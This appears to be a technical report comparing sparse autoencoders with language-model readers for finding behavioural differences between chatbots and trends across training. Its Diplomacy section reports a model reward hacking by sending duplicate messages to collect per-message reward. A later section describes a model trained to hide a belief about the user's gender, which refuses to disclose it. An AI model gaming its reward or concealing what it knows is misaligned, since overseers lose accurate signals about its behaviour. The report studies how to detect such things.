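For the main comparison, Jiang and colleagues collected ten models' answers to 1,000 real chatbot prompts. They looked for what was distinctive about each of xAI's Grok-4, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other seven models were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which reasons at length before answering. The differences below are in percentage points, each measured against the closest other model.

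| Model | More frequent in its answers | Difference | Closest other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | polite offers of further help | 46.3 | GPT-5 |
| Grok-4 | requests for more context | 45.6 | GPT-5 |
| Grok-4 | disclaimers about reliability or subjectivity | 20.4 | Qwen3-235B, reasoning |
| Grok-4 | admissions that it may have misunderstood | 19.3 | Qwen3-235B, reasoning |
| GPT-OSS-120B | tables | 38.1 | Qwen3-235B, reasoning |
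| GPT-OSS-120B | malformed special characters | 35.4 | Qwen3-235B, reasoning |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | eager openings such as "Of course!" | 50.9 | Qwen3-235B |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often than the other nine models. One prompt was a riddle about eggs in a carton that ended with the question of how many eggs had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that there was no basket earlier in the riddle, answered for several possible meanings, and asked for more context in case none was right.

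The differences are far too large to be due to chance, but some of them may reflect the same habit. A closing line such as "let me know if you meant something else" is both an offer of help and a request for context, which could explain why the top two numbers are so close. The malformed characters may come from the software that transmitted or stored GPT-OSS-120B's answers rather than from the model, and the text alone isn't enough to tell which.

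Jiang and colleagues used the same method to study how a short instruction changes a model's answers. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming problems, once without a system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) and once with a line telling it that it was being evaluated. With the line, it stated the aim of the problem more often, by 23.4 points, and gave more structured, step-by-step solutions, by 22.3 points. A line telling it that it had been deployed in production also made it break problems into steps more often, by 18.2 points. The experiment had no neutral system prompt for comparison, so the changes under the evaluation line could reflect more effort during a test or the effect of having any system prompt at all.

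### Five generations of OpenAI models

The procedure can also track how a company's models change over time. Jiang and colleagues took the answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 gave to 1,000 prompts and kept only the latents that became more frequent with every release. They sorted these by total increase and relabelled the top 50.

The judge confirmed four trends. Newer models use more hyphenated compounds and more list-like layouts, give more nuanced explanations that mention trade-offs or criticisms, and, starting with GPT-4.1, offer more personalised follow-ups. The judge's check was necessary because five numbers in random order have a 1 in 120 chance of being in rising order, so several hundred of the 65,536 latents could rise from release to release by accident.

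In a second search, Jiang and colleagues looked for changes under particular kinds of prompt. They calculated the normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) between latents in the prompts and latents in the answers, and kept about 70 pairs whose association had grown with each newer model. Largely out of interest, they picked a pair that linked role-play in the prompt with poetic descriptions of nature in the answer. After relabelling the second latent, they suspected that newer models increasingly personify objects when playing a character.

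They then had GPT-4o write 185 new role-play prompts and ran all five models on them. The judge found more personification in the newer models' responses, including almost all of GPT-5's. This is better evidence than the four general trends, because they tested the idea on different prompts from the ones that suggested it.

### "I hope it is correct"

The search for associations can also uncover something a model learned by accident. Tulu-3 is an open chat model that Allen AI trained from Llama 3.1 8B, and its training data is public. In a sample of 10,000 prompts and answers from that data, Jiang and colleagues found that latents for maths, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts coincided with latents for hope in the answers. This happened because many of the answers to maths problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct."

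The training data alone could not show whether Tulu-3 had learned the habit, or what would trigger it. Jiang and colleagues compared prompts whose answers contained the phrase with prompts whose answers did not, and identified five features that might matter. They then generated new problems that varied these features separately, such as whether a problem had several numbered parts or only one, whether it had a named character or none, and whether it was about programming or maths.

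Tulu-3 produced the phrase on the new problems, while Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B never did. Problems with several parts and a character triggered the phrase even when they were about programming, and problems with a single part and no character triggered it less. The model had evidently learned the form of the training problems as well as their subject.

The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the training data. It's unclear whether Tulu-3's developers meant their model to learn it. The SAE suggested where to look, but the evidence about Tulu-3 came from the new prompts, which anyone could rerun without an SAE.

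### Reading thousands of games of Diplomacy

Chatbot answers are short and independent of each other. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a reader model on much longer texts to see how a model changes during training. The texts were records of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often betray each other. The generating model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, learned the game by reinforcement learning, in which it played many games and training made the behaviour that earned more reward more likely.

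The records came from two training runs, one that improved the model's play and one that did not. Each run had 25 steps of 128 games, for 6,400 records in total. Most of the analysis used 900 records from the successful run, each about 50,000 tokens long. The 27B chat version of Gemma 3, with a Gemma Scope 2 SAE of about 262,000 latents at layer 31, read each record in overlapping stretches of 1,024 tokens. Only tokens written by the player counted, so the game's messages could not affect the results.

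For each latent and game, Yan and colleagues calculated the maximum, the sum, the mean and a yes-or-no value, then measured how strongly each rose or fell during training. Combining the sum with a rank correlation most often led to features that passed a later test. Unlike the maximum, the sum reflects how often the model does something in a game, but it also grows with the game's length.

Single latents were often too narrow to be informative, so a language model labelled them, rated how interesting they were, discarded the dull ones and grouped the rest. One group combined four latents for Napoleon, empires and royal titles. Its activation rose during training, and two of the latents rose sharply at step 13, as the model being trained, playing France, began to write like an emperor. Other groups showed that model correcting itself mid-thought, dividing the map into "your area" and "my area",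 and switching to foreign languages during negotiations.

One latent led to a case of reward hacking, where a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend. The game paid 0.02 points for each message during certain phases, and the model had started sending duplicate messages. On investigating, Yan and colleagues found that it was also writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A keyword search confirmed both behaviors. Apparently the model had learned to repeat itself more generally than it needed to for the reward.

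The SAE also showed a difference between the two runs before their rewards diverged around step 9. From step 6, a latent for correctly ending a phase of the game changed sharply in the good run and stayed flat in the bad one. This could be a useful early warning, but the comparison covers only one run of each kind, and Yan and colleagues already knew which run had failed when they made it.

### Do people find these features useful?

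Yan and colleagues tested their findings in two studies with people, with very different results. In the first, three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing their source. They found 85% of the grouped SAE features helpful and 83% clear enough to apply to new examples. Single SAE features scored lower, at 63% and 72%. Hypotheses from a language model that had summarised the games scored slightly higher than the groups, at 90% and 86%.

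The next test measured whether features that sounded helpful also helped with a task. It gave three language models pairs of 250-token excerpts, one from early and one from late in training, and asked which came later. Giving them the hypothesis significantly improved their answers for 26 of 29 grouped features, but for only 9 of 20 single features and 3 of 14 hypotheses from summaries. One excerpt in each pair came from passages where the feature was active, which made the test easier because the language models mainly had to recognise the feature. However, the average improvement was similar when both excerpts were chosen at random.

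In the second study, 32 volunteers did the same task for 18 hypotheses. Without a hint they were right 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Seven of the 12 SAE hypotheses raised their accuracy and five lowered it. The hint that the model increasingly claims territory as its own raised accuracy by 52 points, and the hint about the imperial role-play raised it by 35. The hint about foreign languages lowered accuracy by 28 points, even though it had raised the language models' accuracy by 34. In several of the pairs, neither excerpt contained any foreign language, so people could not use the hint. Of the six hypotheses from summaries, only one helped.

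The numbers for individual hypotheses are very uncertain, because the study collected only 277 responses, or about 15 per hypothesis, including those without a hint. Still, the contrast with the first study is a reason not to judge features by how interesting they sound. It also shows a practical problem with rare features, since a habit can increase over thousands of games and still be absent from most short excerpts, where it can't help readers tell early games from late ones.

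### Giving the findings to an untrained model

Finally, Yan and colleagues tried to use their findings to improve a model's play. They added ten behaviours, each with three examples, to the system prompt of the original Qwen3 model, which had not trained on Diplomacy. The behaviours included building coalitions against a common enemy, issuing clear ultimatums and proposing formal treaties. The average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, a gain of 14.2%.

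Yan and colleagues describe ten games with the additions and ten without. They report a t-value of 2.91 (a measure of how large a difference is compared with its uncertainty), with p = 0.006, but their averages and spreads give that value only with 20 games in each condition. With ten, t would be about 2.06, just below the usual threshold for significance.

It is also unclear how much of the gain is due to the SAE. Two of the ten behaviours, focusing on Germany as an opponent and taking calculated risks, match hypotheses that came from the language model's summaries. The 30 examples may have helped on their own, since they showed the untrained model what confident negotiation looks like. A third group of games, with examples chosen at random from the same records, would have shown whether the selected behaviours caused the gain.

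## Is an SAE better than asking a language model to read the text?

The SAE procedure already uses a language model to describe the latents and check the results, so perhaps that model could do the whole job without the SAE. In December 2025, Jiang and colleagues found the SAE better than a language model alone. Two months later, Kempf and colleagues gave the language model a better procedure and found the two about equal. The papers share an author, Neel Nanda, and conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

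### Differences between chatbots

Jiang and colleagues tested two methods that don't use an SAE. In both, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads all the answers to each prompt and lists the properties that only the target model's answer has. The first method summarises these lists in batches of 100 prompts, then condenses the summaries into at most ten hypotheses. The second turns each listed difference into an ordinary embedding, groups the embeddings into ten clusters, and has a language model describe each cluster from its five most central members. The same LLM judge checked the hypotheses from all the methods.

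On average, the SAE's hypotheses had larger confirmed differences. The table shows the largest one that each method found, in percentage points.

| Texts compared | SAE | Language model, summaries | Language model, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 and nine other chatbots | 46.3 | 17.7 | 46.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B and nine others | 38.1 | 16.6 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and nine others | 50.9 | 7.6 | 13.1 |
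| LLaVA-NeXT and Vicuna | 15.9 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a deployment prompt | 18.2 | 16.4 | 17.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without an evaluation prompt | 23.4 | 17.1 | 20.0 |

Clustering and the SAE found differences of almost the same size for Grok-4's offers of further help and GPT-OSS-120B's tables. The SAE found a larger difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this may come mostly from how the hypotheses were worded. The SAE hypothesis was about eager openings such as "Of course!", while the clustering one was about engaging, reassuring or appreciative opening remarks. Both probably describe the same habit, but the clustering description is vaguer and also fits many of the other chatbots' openings, which makes the difference between Gemini and the others smaller.

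Smaller differences can be more useful to know about than larger ones. LLaVA-NeXT is the chatbot Vicuna further trained to handle images. The SAE's top hypothesis was that LLaVA-NeXT appeals more to common knowledge than Vicuna does, apparently because it inserts stray words such as "everybody" and "nobody" into its answers. The language model missed this but found that LLaVA-NeXT reasons badly more often (by 5.3 points) and makes more factual errors (by 2.3 points). Most people choosing between the two chatbots would care more about the errors.

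Jiang and colleagues also counted how many of the target's answers had at least one hypothesis that was true of the target alone. The SAE did better than the language model with ten chatbots, but only as well or slightly worse with two sets of answers. A likely reason is that the language model has to describe in a few phrases how one answer differs from nine others, then summarise a thousand such descriptions. A latent means the same thing in every answer, so the SAE procedure only has to count how often it appears.

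In the tests with known differences, GPT-5 did better than the SAE on film genres and about as well on tones. Asked for one sentence on the main difference between two sets of texts, GPT-5 scored 0.90 on genres and 0.78 on tones. The SAE, with five labels to choose from each time, scored 0.75 and 0.80.

### What the lower cost includes

The claim that language models cost 2 to 8 times as much refers to tokens, not money. These are the totals in millions:

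| Comparison | SAE: Llama | SAE: Gemini | Language model, summaries | Language model, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three targets among ten chatbots | 2.4 | 1.1 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT and Vicuna | 0.34 | 0.36 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Two system prompts and none | 6.3 | 1.1 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

The saving is largest for the ten chatbots because running their answers through Llama once is enough for all three targets, while Gemini has to read the answers again for each target.

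These totals cover only the search for hypotheses. Both approaches also need a judge to check the hypotheses. Checking the four confirmed hypotheses about Grok-4 on 1,000 answers from each of ten models takes 40,000 calls to the judge. If the 2.4 million Llama tokens are one pass through those 10,000 answers, an average answer has 240 tokens, and the judge reads at least 9.6 million tokens for Grok-4 alone. That is more than the SAE procedure used to find hypotheses about all three targets. Kempf and colleagues reduce the amount of text their judge reads by having it check up to ten hypotheses in one call.

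### Rare combinations of properties

The SAE's advantage is clearer in the search for properties that occur together. In the test with ten artificial texts added to 990 from the Pile, Jiang and colleagues also gave all 1,000 texts to a language model ten times, in a different order each time, and asked for up to ten correlations. The language model found the planted combinations in some orders but not in others, even with its randomness set to zero.

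They then planted texts in a collection of 10,000 and gave the collection to the language model in ten batches. The table shows the number of batches in which the model found each combination, for each share of planted texts.

| Planted combination | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball rules and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic style | 0 | 1 | 2 |
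| Economics and conservative opinions | 1 | 3 | 6 |

At 1%, the language model found every combination at least once, so someone reading all ten lists could have noticed them. The SAE's test was also easier in one respect, because Jiang and colleagues picked out the right pairs of latents with keywords such as "Croatian" and "emoji", which a user who did not know the answer could not do.

On real data, though, the language model missed the link between maths problems and the word "hope" in Tulu-3's training data. Some of its suggestions were also wrong. For instance, it proposed that internet comments criticising media bias tend to discuss Russian interference in elections, but no comment in a sample of 1,000 did both.

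An SAE can only find combinations of features in its dictionary. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with a Gemma 2 2B SAE of about 16,000 latents, the SAE recovered none of the planted combinations. For example, it had no latent with "Croatian" or "Slavic" in its label.

### Searching six collections

For search, Jiang and colleagues compared the SAE with embeddings, which are much cheaper than having a language model read every text. They used six collections of 10,000 texts and wrote 30 to 50 queries for each. The strongest alternative to the SAE was an OpenAI embedding combined with a language model that wrote example phrases for each query.

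The score is average precision. For each relevant text in the ranked results, take the share of texts from the top of the list through that one that are relevant. The score is the average of these shares. If a query has two relevant texts, ranked first and fourth, its score is (1/1 + 2/4) ÷ 2 = 0.75. The table gives averages over all queries.

| Collection | Embedding with example phrases | SAE | Both rankings combined |
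|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

The SAE was clearly better than the language model on three collections, about equal on two and worse on one. Combining their rankings gave the best result on every collection except the reasoning traces, which suggests that the two methods find different texts.

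The results varied widely between queries, which the averages don't show. The SAE raised the score from 0.235 to 0.810 for prompts that mix languages, from 0.513 to 0.945 for texts in question-and-answer format, and from 0.192 to 0.667 for reasoning that involves picturing a problem.

Other queries did much worse. The score for prompts requesting a fictional story fell from 0.719 to 0.110 because the top latent was too broad and responded to any request for creative writing. For short answers, the score fell from 0.657 to 0.434, and the top latent was labeled as being about instructions to be brief, which a short answer need not contain. For stories with an AI or robot as a character, the score fell from 0.579 to 0.267, and the top latent was about AI as a technology.

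The benchmark cannot show whether the SAE searches better than a language model that reads every text. A language model labelled the texts as relevant or not, so its judgements count as correct by definition.

### A better procedure for the language model

Kempf and colleagues still have Gemini 2.5 Flash list the differences between two answers to the same prompt, but they replace the models' names with a neutral word before clustering, so that "Model A is wordier" and "Model B is wordier" land in the same cluster. The clustering algorithm chooses the number of clusters from the data instead of always producing ten. Gemini then turns each cluster into one hypothesis about the model that most of its differences describe. They drop the cluster if fewer than 65% of its differences are about that model.

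To make the comparison fair, they let the SAE procedure produce 40 hypotheses instead of 10. Gemini also rewrote its hypotheses in the style of the other method's, so that style would not affect the ratings. Both methods worked from two models' answers to 1,000 real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The main evaluation used 500 other prompts.

In the evaluation, the judge sees a prompt, both answers in random order and a hypothesis. It decides which answer fits the hypothesis better, or that neither does, without knowing which model the hypothesis is about. Let n₊ be the number of prompts on which it picks the predicted model, n₋ the number on which it picks the other one, and n the total. Then

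frequency f = (n₊ + n₋) ÷ n

accuracy acc = n₊ ÷ (n₊ + n₋)

Jiang and colleagues had scored hypotheses by a difference in frequency, which corresponds here to (n₊ − n₋) ÷ n. Since n₊ = n × f × acc and n₋ = n × f × (1 − acc), this is the same as

difference = f × (2 acc − 1)

Two hypotheses can get similar scores on this single measure even if one is right much more often when it applies. One hypothesis from Kempf and colleagues has a frequency of 17.2% and an accuracy of 96.5%, and another has a frequency of 39.1% and an accuracy of 71.3%, yet their differences are almost equal, at 16.0 and 16.7 points.

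Kempf and colleagues added two ratings from 1 to 5, averaged over GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4. Interestingness is how much a difference would matter to a researcher or user if it were real. Abstraction level runs from 1, for single words and punctuation, to 5, for a model's general way of reasoning or dealing with people. A higher level isn't always better, because a description like "gives better answers" is abstract but not very informative.

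### Three pairs of models

The first pair was Qwen-2.5-7B before and after training on risky financial advice, which also makes the model give harmful advice on other subjects. Both methods detected the harmful advice. The language model's hypothesis was that the new version gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This applied to 3.4% of prompts, with 100% accuracy. The SAE's hypothesis described advice that is potentially harmful or against common practice, often presented as a simple or overconfident solution. This applied to five times as many prompts (17.2%), with 96.5% accuracy.

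Only the language model detected that the answers had become much shorter. Its hypothesis about length applied to 82.6% of the prompts, with 94.2% accuracy. It also detected more invented facts. The SAE had no single latent to count for either change, since length and truth are properties of the whole answer. But an SAE can sometimes detect length indirectly. For the second pair of models, it detected shorter answers through latents active just before the end of a text.

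That second pair was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and a copy trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method found the assumption. Both reported side effects of the training instead, such as shorter and more repetitive answers.

To find out why, Kempf and colleagues asked the copy what to wear to a wedding. It assumed the user was a woman, so the training had worked. But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were likely to prompt this assumption. They generated 200 answers per model to each of the 57, and both models assumed the user was a woman less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. A larger test with 513 suitable prompts had the same result.

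The judge was also unreliable on this question. Two answers about packing for Morocco recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge decided that only one of them assumed a female user.

The third pair was two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods found that the newer version used more tables. The language model's description was that it "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which draw tables in plain text. The two descriptions were about equally accurate, at 96.5% and 95.7%, but their abstraction ratings were 3.0 and 1.33. A count confirmed that tables had increased from 0.7% to 13.9% of answers. Only the SAE method explicitly reported more mathematical notation, and a count confirmed that equations had increased from 5.2% to 11.1%.

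Across the three experiments, the SAE's hypotheses and the language model's were similar in accuracy, frequency and interestingness, though the SAE did slightly better in some cases. On the Gemini models, for example, its average accuracy was 72.3%, against 63.4% for the language model. The language model's hypotheses were consistently more abstract, and the judge usually confirmed more of them on the texts they came from.

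Each of Kempf and colleagues' three experiments compared two models, a task on which Jiang and colleagues had also found little difference in how much the methods covered. Kempf and colleagues did not test comparisons of many models or searches for rare combinations, where the SAE had done best, so those results still stand.

### Two later comparisons

In the Diplomacy study, grouped SAE features helped language models tell early games from late ones far more often than hypotheses from summaries did. Part of the difference comes from how the summaries were made. Gemini shortened each record from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, then summarised the summaries for each training step, and Claude Opus 4.5 looked for trends. This process favours patterns that span a whole game, such as proposing a pact while secretly planning to attack the same player. Yan and colleagues tested the hypotheses on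 250-token excerpts, where such a plan is hard to see but imperial titles, one of the SAE's findings, fit easily.

In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) ran a test with known answers on summaries of US Congress bills. Their SAE was trained on embeddings of whole texts, whereas the downloadable SAEs in this report were trained on a language model's activations at each token. They built two sets of bills that differed in several topics and scored how well each method recovered the differences in social policy, on the same 0-to-1 scale as the film genre test.

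When social policy was as common as the other topics, the SAE scored 0.557 and a language model about 0.33. Their scores were similar on F1, a second measure that compares how the hypotheses and the true differences sort new texts, at 0.394 for the SAE and 0.410 for the language model. When social policy made up a fifth of one set, the SAE scored 0.393 and the language model about 0.06, but the ordinary SAE method was barely better than a random baseline, which scored 0.347.

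The biggest improvement came from a statistical correction. Xu and colleagues compared bills only with others on the same topic and gave rare topics more weight, which raised the SAE's score in the unbalanced test to 0.730. A fixed table of latents makes this kind of correction easy because the table can go into the same regression methods that economists use. Telling the language model which topics mattered did not help it in the unbalanced test.

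### What no reader can find in a text

The experiment with Gemma shows a limit that applies to SAEs, language models and people. If a hidden belief doesn't change the wording of a model's answers to a set of prompts, no reader can use those answers to distinguish the model from an otherwise identical one without the belief. A wider SAE, a more capable judge or more answers to the same prompts wouldn't help.

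Different prompts can help, as the wedding question did. If the assumption appears in 7% of answers to the 57 suitable prompts, it affects only about four of the 1,000 answers, or 0.4 percentage points. The same habit would be much easier to notice in a set containing only questions about clothes or personal relationships. But someone would have to suspect a hidden assumption about gender before choosing those prompts, and the main appeal of both methods is that they can find differences nobody suspected.

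A model's activations can contain information that its output leaves out. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) asked a model with the same kind of training, "Just between us, what's my gender?" The model refused to say that it knew, but its activations during the refusal contained strong signals of the female gender. One of the tools they tried was an SAE on the model's middle layer. Llama would have had only the text of the refusal.

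An active latent in the reader model shows how that model represents the text, which is not evidence of what the generating model was computing. Suppose a chatbot writes that 17 × 24 is 418 (the right answer is 408), and a latent for arithmetic errors becomes active in Llama. This may show that Llama represents the answer as wrong, but the chatbot's own activations may have contained no sign of the error. The chatbot could also have made the mistake on purpose. Llama's activations would be the same in both cases because the text is the same. A latent labelled "deception" that is active on Grok-4's answer is therefore a reason to look at the answer, but it does not show that Grok-4 intended to deceive anyone.

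### Prices and the choice of tool

Falling prices for language models weaken the SAE's case, but not equally for every task. Let p_L be the price of processing a token with Llama and its SAE, and p_G the price of a Gemini token. For the ten chatbots, the SAE procedure is cheaper than the summarising version as long as

2.4 p_L + 1.1 p_G < 25.3 p_G

which holds until a Llama token costs about ten times as much as a Gemini token. The same calculation gives a limit of 3.9 times for LLaVA-NeXT and Vicuna, and 2.3 times for the system prompts. If the two prices were equal and Gemini's then fell to a fifth, the language model would become cheaper for both of the smaller comparisons, but not for the ten chatbots. This is only a rough guide, since providers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads.

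Jiang and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash for its low cost, and anyone using the language-model method can now switch to one of the much stronger models released since. A newer model can also improve the labels and checks in the SAE procedure, but Llama 3.3 and its dictionary stay the same.

For a single comparison of two models, a language model is usually the better choice. It is easier to set up, its descriptions are easier to understand, and it can detect properties of a whole answer, such as length or invented facts. An SAE is more useful for a large collection of texts that someone will search or compare many times, for rare combinations of properties, and for analyses that have to control for topic.

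An SAE and a language model also work well in sequence. Jiang and colleagues had a language model reorder the SAE's top 50 search results. This raised the share of relevant texts among the first ten from 71% to 88% for chatbot prompts and from 86% to 95% for short stories, but lowered it slightly for reasoning traces, from 63% to 61%.

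## How well do the features work on text unlike their training data?

Goodfire trained its SAEs on chatbot conversations, but Jiang and colleagues used one to analyze biology abstracts, short stories and reasoning traces. In such cases, only the text changes, not the host model or the SAE. The SAE may reconstruct the activations poorly because they contain directions it has not learned. Even if it reconstructs them well, a latent may respond to something that its label, based on other texts, does not describe. In published tests, common features work fairly well on new kinds of text, but rare ones are often missing.

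### Text that the host model wrote

Someone checking a chatbot's behaviour would mostly run the SAE on text the chatbot produced, but published quality figures often come from other text. For example, McDougall and colleagues evaluated their SAEs on text like Gemma's pretraining data unless they note otherwise.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, tested SAEs on generated text directly. They had base models write from only a start-of-text marker and trained TopK SAEs on 100 to 150 million tokens of the output. They trained other SAEs on the Pile and on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, for comparison. They measured reconstruction error and added loss on five collections, including the generated text. SAEs trained on the Pile did about as well as those trained on the model's own writing, while those trained on FineWeb did worse overall. In these tests, the choice of web collection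 for training mattered more than whether a person or the model had written the training text.

Training SAEs on text generated by the model itself did reduce the number of fake latents in five of seven models. Cho and colleagues call a latent fake if it is active on more than 10% of random token sequences, which have no content to detect.

They also trained each SAE twice from different random starting points and counted how many latents had a close match in the other version. For Pythia 2.8B, 29% matched when the SAEs were trained on the model's own text, 23% on text from a smaller Pythia model, and 13% to 22% on three collections of instructions and answers. For Pythia 1.4B, two of the three instruction collections gave almost exactly the same match rate as the model's own text. These results don't cover chat or reasoning models, and the text a base model writes without a prompt is quite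 different from a chatbot's reply.

To study reasoning, some researchers have trained new SAEs instead of reusing existing ones. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) describes two SAEs for a 7B model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. One SAE was trained on 108 million tokens that included written-out reasoning, and the other on 65 million tokens of answers without it. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) used DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces on maths, science and code. A new SAE may well suit such text better, but training one does not show how badly an existing SAE would have done.

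Existing SAEs can find at least some features of reasoning. Goodfire's SAE had no reasoning traces from R1 in its training data, yet it beat ordinary embeddings when Jiang and colleagues searched such traces. But those traces were all shorter than 2,048 tokens, and a reasoning model can write many times that for one answer. McDougall and colleagues also measured reconstruction on short sequences, of 1,024 tokens. An activation depends on all the text before it, so activations late in a long trace may be unlike any that the SAE learned from.

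### The refusal direction

In the forum post *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) directly compared web text and chats as training data for SAEs for the same model. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. One learned from 400 million tokens of the Pile and the other from 400 million tokens of LMSYS-Chat-1M, with all other settings the same. They then tested both SAEs on both kinds of text.

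| SAE trained on | Tested on | L0 | FVU | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Chats | 57 | 18.8% | 0.39 |
| The Pile | Chats | 75 | 24.6% | 0.50 |
| The Pile | The Pile | 63 | 19.2% | 0.28 |
| Chats | The Pile | 71 | 25.9% | 0.62 |

Each SAE used more latents on unfamiliar text, yet explained less of the variance. These averages come from only 20 texts per test, but the pattern is the same in both directions.

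The loss was much greater for one feature, the "refusal direction" that earlier research had found in chat models. This direction is the difference between the average activation at the end of harmful instructions and at the end of harmless ones. Kissane and colleagues tried to rebuild it from a few latents of each SAE. They needed more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE. The chat SAE's most important latent was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The Pile SAE's two most important latents were often active at the end of answers and on line breaks in chemistry texts. A user could not have predicted such a large gap from the table.

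Some of the gap could be luck, because Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE on each dataset for this model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that when only the random starting weights of an SAE with 131,000 latents were changed, just 30% of the features appeared in both versions. But Kissane and colleagues repeated the comparison with two SAEs trained on the base version of Qwen, and the one trained on chats again did better. It even reconstructed the refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model without chat data.

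Kissane and colleagues had hoped that people could train an SAE once and reuse it for any task, but concluded that this now seemed much less likely. Of the later releases, Goodfire's SAEs and the chat SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 were trained on conversations. Those in Qwen-Scope were not, so they are the most likely to lack a good latent for refusals.

### Larger readers and wider dictionaries

Jiang and colleagues tested how accurate latents' labels are on different kinds of text, using 1,000 texts each from the Pile, biology abstracts and GPT-5's replies to chatbot prompts. They randomly picked 100 latents that were active in more than 10% of the texts. An LLM judge decided which texts had the property described by each latent's label.

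They scored the agreement with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of texts with the latent active that really have the property. Recall is the share of texts with the property in which the latent is active. Suppose a latent is active in 200 texts, the judge finds the property in 180, and 120 texts are in both groups. Precision is 120 ÷ 200 = 60%, recall is 120 ÷ 180 = 67%, and

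F1 = 2 × 120 ÷ (200 + 180) = 0.63

A language model wrote new labels for the features of Goodfire's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B SAEs, using ten active and ten inactive texts from each collection. With these labels, the two SAEs scored about the same on the Pile and the biology abstracts. The larger model's SAE had a clearly higher median only on GPT-5's replies, which resemble the SAEs' training data.

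With Goodfire's original labels, which came from chats, the 70B reader's scores were similar on all three collections, and the 8B reader's were fairly stable but more spread out. This is encouraging for reusing both an SAE and its labels on a new subject. However, the test left out every latent active in less than a tenth of the texts, so it covered only common features. The 70B SAE also has a higher L0 than the 8B one, so the two differ in more than their hosts.

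When Jiang and colleagues relabelled all the latents with examples from the Pile, search improved on collections similar to the Pile. Relabelling with examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M improved search on chats. In these cases the latents already responded to the right texts, and only the labels were a poor match. Relabelling costs much less than training a new SAE. With the pipeline of Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 65,536 new labels cost about $13.

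An SAE's width can matter more than the size of its host model. A 65K-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B recovered some of the planted combinations that the 16K one had missed, though with much more noise than the Llama SAE. In Jiang and colleagues' search tests, 16K SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B did about equally well, and wider SAEs improved the results for both models. Someone choosing among the Gemma SAEs should therefore try a wider SAE before a larger host model. McDougall and colleagues found that wider SAEs for Gemma 3 1B also reconstructed activations better, but width had little effect on how well labels predicted the latents' activity.

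The Gemma readers belong to a different model family from the Llama reader, are much smaller and have had no chat training, so it is hard to know why they did worse.

### Why rare concepts go missing

An SAE has a limited number of latents, and training favours those that reduce the loss most. Suppose a concept occurs on a share p of the training tokens. A latent for it would reduce the squared error on those tokens by g, but each use costs a sparsity penalty of λ. Averaged over all tokens, the latent improves the loss by

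gain = p × (g − λ)

In an invented example with λ = 1, a latent for Croatian would reduce the error by 11 on 1 token in 100,000. After subtracting λ each time the latent is active, the average gain is 0.0001 per token. A latent for commas in lists would reduce the error by only 1.1, but on 1 token in 100, for an average gain of 0.001. The comma latent would therefore lower the loss ten times as much, even though the Croatian latent helps far more where it applies.

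More text of the same kind does not change this. A training set of 4 billion tokens would include 40,000 tokens of Croatian, which is plenty to learn from, but also 40 million of the commas. A wider SAE has room for less valuable latents, but very rare concepts may need far more width. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites an estimate by Anthropic researchers that a concept found once in a billion tokens may need an SAE with a billion latents. The same researchers found that Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of them, as *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) points out.

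When an SAE lacks a latent for a concept, broader latents often respond instead, so the gap is easy to miss. In Kissane and colleagues' Pile SAE, the latent closest to the refusal direction seemed to be about harm in general and was often active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". Web text often covers harmful subjects but rarely includes harmful instructions to a chatbot. A user who saw a sensible label about harm might not realise that the SAE had no separate latent for a request the model was about to refuse.

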